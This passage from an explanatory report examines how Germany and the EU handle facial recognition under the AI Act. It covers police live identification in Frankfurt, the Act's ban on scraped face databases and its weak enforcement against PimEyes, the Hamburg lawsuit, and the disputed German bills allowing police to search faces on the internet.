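Hahn called the text an "attack on civil rights" and warned of a use of the technology otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China. Her complaint about the missing court approval is correct, as the text of the law shows. The best reply is that police also search fingerprint archives for unknown suspects, and that asking a judge each time would slow down routine work. Her comparison with China is a prediction, and defenders can cite the rule that forbids untargeted searches against it.

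Breyer supported the warning that police would leave live systems on every day by pointing out that more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences. At the hypothetical error rate used earlier, a watch list of 6,000 faces would produce about 600 false alerts for every 100,000 travellers. A judge who took the limits on time, place and people seriously ought to reject such a search. But the Act doesn't cap how long a search can last or how many people a watch list can include, and police could obtain one approval after another.

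Another objection is that regulating biometric surveillance makes it seem acceptable. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* says the EU is for the first time setting conditions for using these systems instead of banning most of them. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) warns that the wide exceptions may help to legitimise them. Defenders can reply that a country without its own law may not run live searches at all, and that every country may adopt stricter rules for both live and retrospective identification. Campaigners tried to use that freedom in Germany through an open letter, published by AlgorithmWatch (2024) on the day of Parliament's vote, in which 17 organisations, including the Catholic charity Caritas and a federation of football fans' legal-aid groups, called for people there to be able to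 live free of mass surveillance.

### Frankfurt, Italy and the German federal police

Hesse was the first German state to use live face recognition. It had amended its police law in December 2024, and the Greens in the state parliament challenged parts of that law before Hesse's constitutional court in their *Normenkontrollantrag* (2025). In August 2025 the interior minister, Roman Poseck, presented the system police were testing in the district around Frankfurt's main station. Euro Security's *AI-supported video analysis* (2025) lists searching for missing persons as one of the system's aims.

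The cameras cover an area where many people have reasons not to want to be recognised. In December 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte sued together with Doña Carmen, a support centre for sex workers in the district. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* explains that the system also captures sex workers on their way to the centre, and that the police collect and analyse data on everyone in view. The plaintiffs filed their full statement of claim with Frankfurt's administrative court in April 2026.

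The Frankfurt example supports the campaigners' point that even a narrow exception requires equipment. It is weaker evidence for their prediction that police will go beyond the permitted purposes, because the lawsuit challenges the scanning itself.

Opponents in Italy used the need for a national law to at least gain time. On 30 July 2026, the Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on new rules for face recognition and video surveillance after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026).

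The German government faced a similar delay with its bill on the federal police, who guard the country's railway stations. In July 2026 taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had voted to let the force match biometric data in real time. But the vote had fallen short of the majority the bill needed. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported that the Bundestag voted again on 25 September, this time with the required majority, and that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, also approved the law.

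## Whether the ban on face databases is enforced in Germany

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has forbidden anyone to market or use AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping. The police have no exception from this ban, although they do have exceptions from the ban on live identification. The search engine PimEyes, which seems to build its database through such scraping, is still available in Germany, and the federal government wants its own police to use facial recognition to search the internet.

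### PimEyes and the wording of the ban

In the October 2026 report, Köver writes that a PimEyes user needs only a screenshot or a quick snapshot of a stranger. The user uploads it, ticks a few boxes to accept the terms and gets results within seconds. A monthly subscription costs €32.90 in Germany and covers up to 75 searches a day.

The search is fast because PimEyes has already collected faces from the web and turned each one into a template. The search engine covered 900 million faces in 2020, when Köver's colleagues published *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*. Köver now writes of billions. The pages where the photos appeared very probably lead to a name, a home town or an employer, so a picture taken on a train can be enough to identify someone. Köver quotes a warning from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that this invites stalking and intimidation.

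Köver considers the ban tailor-made for PimEyes, and on most points the wording supports this. The company has a face recognition database built from pictures on the internet, and its software collects whatever faces it finds instead of looking for particular people. A company that finished its database before February 2025 and never added to it might argue that the ban came too late to cover it. PimEyes would struggle to argue this, because *No action taken against PimEyes*, a statement by the Austrian data protection group noyb, reports that it is still adding faces.

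Its lawyers could still argue about what counts as the AI system. A crawler can follow links and download pages without AI, which is needed only afterwards, to find a face in a downloaded picture and calculate the template. Treating both steps as one system is the more natural reading, since otherwise the ban would cover hardly any scrapers.

PimEyes has defended itself by pointing to its users, but Article 5(1)(e) concerns how the company builds its database, and would apply even if every customer searched only for their own face. Köver links to a 2022 netzpolitik.org article whose headline quotes the chief executive: "The human is the stalker, not the search engine." This has some merit, since a woman can use PimEyes to find intimate pictures that someone has posted of her, and a stalker can use it to find out where she works.

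### Almost 18 months without a supervisor

When the ban took effect, no German authority was responsible for enforcing it. The Act gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name a supervisor, and Germany missed that deadline by almost a year. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates electricity and telephone networks, announced its new role on 29 July 2026. Until then, nobody in Germany could impose the Act's fines, which for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

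Köver writes that the agency could now open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. It could demand information and documents from PimEyes to settle whether the ban covers the company. By October it had received one complaint. When netzpolitik.org asked what it intended to do, the agency replied that it does not comment on planned or current proceedings.

That answer is consistent with either an investigation or inaction. The agency had announced its role only eleven weeks before Köver's article appeared, so the headline, "A ban that nobody enforces", is a fairer criticism of the government that took so long to appoint it than of the agency. A single complaint also doesn't show that few people mind, since most people whose faces are in the database have probably never checked.

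The agency did receive more than 40 additional posts for its work on the AI Act, according to a Tagesspiegel report cited in Köver's (2026) article of 2 December, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, put the cost of the new tasks at about €6.2 million a year, including €3.7 million for staff. The staff have far more to supervise than face search engines. Since 2 December they have also had to enforce a new ban on software that makes sexualised deepfakes of real people without their consent. Köver asks of this ban, too, how much it can achieve against obscure online providers.

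### The Hamburg lawsuit

German data protection authorities have had the same problem with PimEyes for years. In May 2021 Stefan Brink, the commissioner for Baden-Württemberg, gave the company four weeks to answer a long list of questions, according to his office (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021). The search engine is still running five years later.

The longest case is in Hamburg, where Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, complained about PimEyes to the city's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority closed the case in November 2025, and Marx went to court on 30 April 2026. Both noyb and the club announced the action, but it is a single lawsuit with Marx as the claimant, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) on the club's website. The lawsuit relies on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection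 law, not the AI Act.

According to noyb, the authority assumes that PimEyes acted unlawfully and should have answered Marx's request to see and delete his data. But it sent the company only an "information letter", arguing that it didn't have to do more because PimEyes is based in Dubai and doesn't respond to enquiries.

PimEyes has also given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and noyb complains that the authority apparently never checked whether any of them was real. noyb's case log lists calls and reminders from late 2022 onwards. In October 2023, noyb sent the authority information from the Polish company register about an address PimEyes had used.

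Officials have a reason to hesitate before spending months on an order that a company in Dubai can ignore. noyb answers that they could act against people and firms within reach. They could freeze the company's money in Europe, require its service providers to delete data, or take measures against its Georgian managing director. It also points out that other authorities have fined Clearview AI millions of euros. Those fines show that a regulator can act against a foreign company, though noyb gives no example of a fine that made Clearview stop.

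If Marx wins, the Hamburg authority will have to reconsider his complaint and probably take measures that have some effect, but the court will not itself ban PimEyes. If the Federal Network Agency acts, it will have the same difficulty getting a company in Dubai to respond to letters, even though the AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. Freezing payments is probably more promising against a business that sells subscriptions to German customers.

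### The police case and Daniela Klette

German police can't lawfully use face recognition to search the internet for a person, though any PimEyes subscriber can do so in seconds. They may compare a wanted person's photo only with pictures in their own databases, such as those taken after an arrest, according to the Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), an analysis by parliament's research service. To find the person on social media, they have to look through profiles by hand.

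The Daniela Klette case made this difference embarrassing. Police had spent decades looking for Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction (RAF), a left-wing terrorist group that dissolved in 1998. Journalists then found her with PimEyes. Biometric Update's *Police set facial recognition on collision course with AI Act in Germany* reports that police later arrested her in Berlin with the help of local sources. The case is good evidence that a face search can find a fugitive whom ordinary police work has missed, but weaker evidence that the search led to the arrest.

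Friedo de Vries, the head of Lower Saxony's state criminal police office, afterwards called for the power to run such searches for offenders who could face more than a year in prison. He acknowledged that there was no legal basis for this. Read literally, his threshold would include ordinary theft, which carries up to five years in Germany.

### Three attempts at a law

The government of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals made the first attempt in 2024, with a "security package" that followed several terrorist attacks. Its counter-terrorism bill, which would have given the police similar search powers, failed in the Bundesrat, and the coalition collapsed before it could try again.

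The next coalition, of Christian and Social Democrats, agreed in May 2025 to let security authorities compare faces with publicly accessible internet data. In July 2025, netzpolitik.org published two drafts from the interior ministry, dated 26 June. The ministries were still discussing them in January 2026.

The cabinet approved a new version of the package in late April 2026. Köver (2026) writes in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that its plans are worryingly similar to the old ones. The package consists of three bills and would give face search powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the federal police. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) could use face recognition to identify asylum seekers, so the searches would also affect people not suspected of a crime.

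A new section 98d of the code of criminal procedure would let investigators automatically compare a suspect's photo with pictures on the internet to identify or locate the person. According to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*, the suspected crime must be of "considerable importance", a term that critics find too broad. Investigators would need a judge's order, whereas an earlier draft required only a prosecutor's. Stefanie Hubig, the Social Democratic justice minister, said it would be negligent to withhold such tools from the authorities and promised that people would continue to make the decisions.

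The Bundestag was due to debate the proposals for the first time on 8 July (dpa-AFX, *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei*, 2026). By then more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against them, according to Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026).

On 21 September the interior committee heard eight experts. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) describes their views as ranging from approval to complete rejection. Köver reports that almost all of them, except those from the police authorities, wanted changes. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, said the government could not use the constitutional court's rulings on video surveillance and number-plate scanning to justify face searches, because faces on the internet are particularly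 sensitive data. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP, who supported the bills, said they separate public data from protected private communication and require a specific reason for each search.

The Bundestag does not appear to have held a final vote on the package by early December 2026. Four days after the hearing, it approved a different bill on live face recognition, which Hausding (2026) describes in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* as a modernisation of the Federal Police Act.

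### Can police search the web without a database?

The package's legality under the AI Act depends largely on whether police can match a suspect's face against the internet without a database of everybody's faces. Article 5(1)(e) forbids building such a database by untargeted scraping.

In *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, a technical opinion for AlgorithmWatch, the Hamburg search engine researcher Dirk Lewandowski (2025) explains what a search engine does before anyone types a query. A crawler downloads pages from a list of known addresses, stores them and adds the links it finds to its queue. Other software then prepares the material, which in a face search engine means calculating a template for every face. Finally, the system builds an index, like the one at the back of a book, so that it doesn't have to go through everything it has stored for each query.

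A "live" search would have to download and check pictures after the police submit the photo. In 2010 Google's image search already held more than ten billion pictures. A program that downloaded and checked 1,000 pictures a second would need almost four months to get through them, and by then much of the web would have changed. More computers would make it faster, but websites block crawlers that send too many requests.

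Lewandowski also considered ways around the problem. Police could limit the crawl to certain websites, but they would miss pictures elsewhere, and a single large platform can hold billions of images. They could use platforms' interfaces for programmers, but few platforms offer them, and those that do restrict access. Or they could send automated queries to ordinary image search engines and run face recognition on the results. But these engines match words or overall appearance, so a search with a picture of a man in a red jacket may mostly find other red jackets.

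He concludes that no face search of the web is feasible without a database. He defines "database" broadly, as any systematic storage of more than one item, however brief. The AI Act does not define the term.

The research service of the Bundestag put his findings to three other experts, who agreed on all the main points. It adds that his verdict of "impracticable" is based on the speed people expect from an ordinary web search. Detectives who have been looking for someone for decades could wait four months. But they would have to repeat the whole crawl for the next suspect unless they kept the templates, which would be a database.

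The experts also discussed "targeted" collection, where police would repeatedly search certain services or a narrow part of the web. They considered this largely theoretical because someone would still have to store and index the pictures. Die Linke's motion focuses more on the legal gaps. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the research service found that the ban does not apply to databases that police create in a targeted investigation or with a system that uses no AI, and that it covers only faces, not voices or gait. National security is exempt, as it is elsewhere in the Act.

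The ban leaves a little room for targeted investigations. If officers download the public photos of a suspect's twenty known friends and look for the suspect in them, they are hardly scraping indiscriminately. This could help to find a burglar who is staying with a friend. It would do little to find a fugitive like Klette, whose new acquaintances the police don't know. To find someone like her, they need to collect pictures of people who have nothing to do with the case, which is untargeted even if they are searching for only one person.

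The government says it will not build a permanent state image database and that live searches through public webcams remain excluded, heise online reports. That argument depends mostly on the word "permanent", which does not appear in Article 5(1)(e). By Lewandowski's definition, a database that police delete after an hour is still a database. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch told the committee that the bills' deletion rules would therefore achieve nothing. In an earlier submission, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had called on the government to withdraw the drafts and ban biometric mass recognition for both public and private bodies.

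Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, offered a different solution at the hearing. She praised the bills for leaving the choice of technology open, because police could then use outside providers such as PimEyes instead of collecting and storing the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver objects that Link did not mention that these providers also break the Act when they collect their data.

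This is Köver's clearest signed statement on the German plans. Before citing the experts, Köver writes that state authorities should not be allowed to do everything that is technically possible, and treats a scraped database as a technical precondition for face search. The September article is more definite about PimEyes than the October report. The report's cautious wording is better supported, because no German regulator has yet decided the question. Köver is right that the Bundestag's researchers confirm the technical finding, but the article on the hearing doesn't mention the legal openings they identified.

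The wording of the Act may support Link's proposal. Article 5(1)(e) forbids the use of systems that create or expand a database, and a customer who only searches an existing one is arguably not using such a system. But PimEyes keeps adding faces, and the BKA's fees would help pay for that. The police would also be customers of a company whose practices Hamburg's data protection authority considers illegal. The Chaos Computer Club and kantorkel attribute this situation to years of inaction by regulators, during which PimEyes became so normal that the government now uses it as a model for legislation. If the Federal Network Agency decides that the ban covers PimEyes, the agency would have to try to shut down a service that the BKA wants to use.
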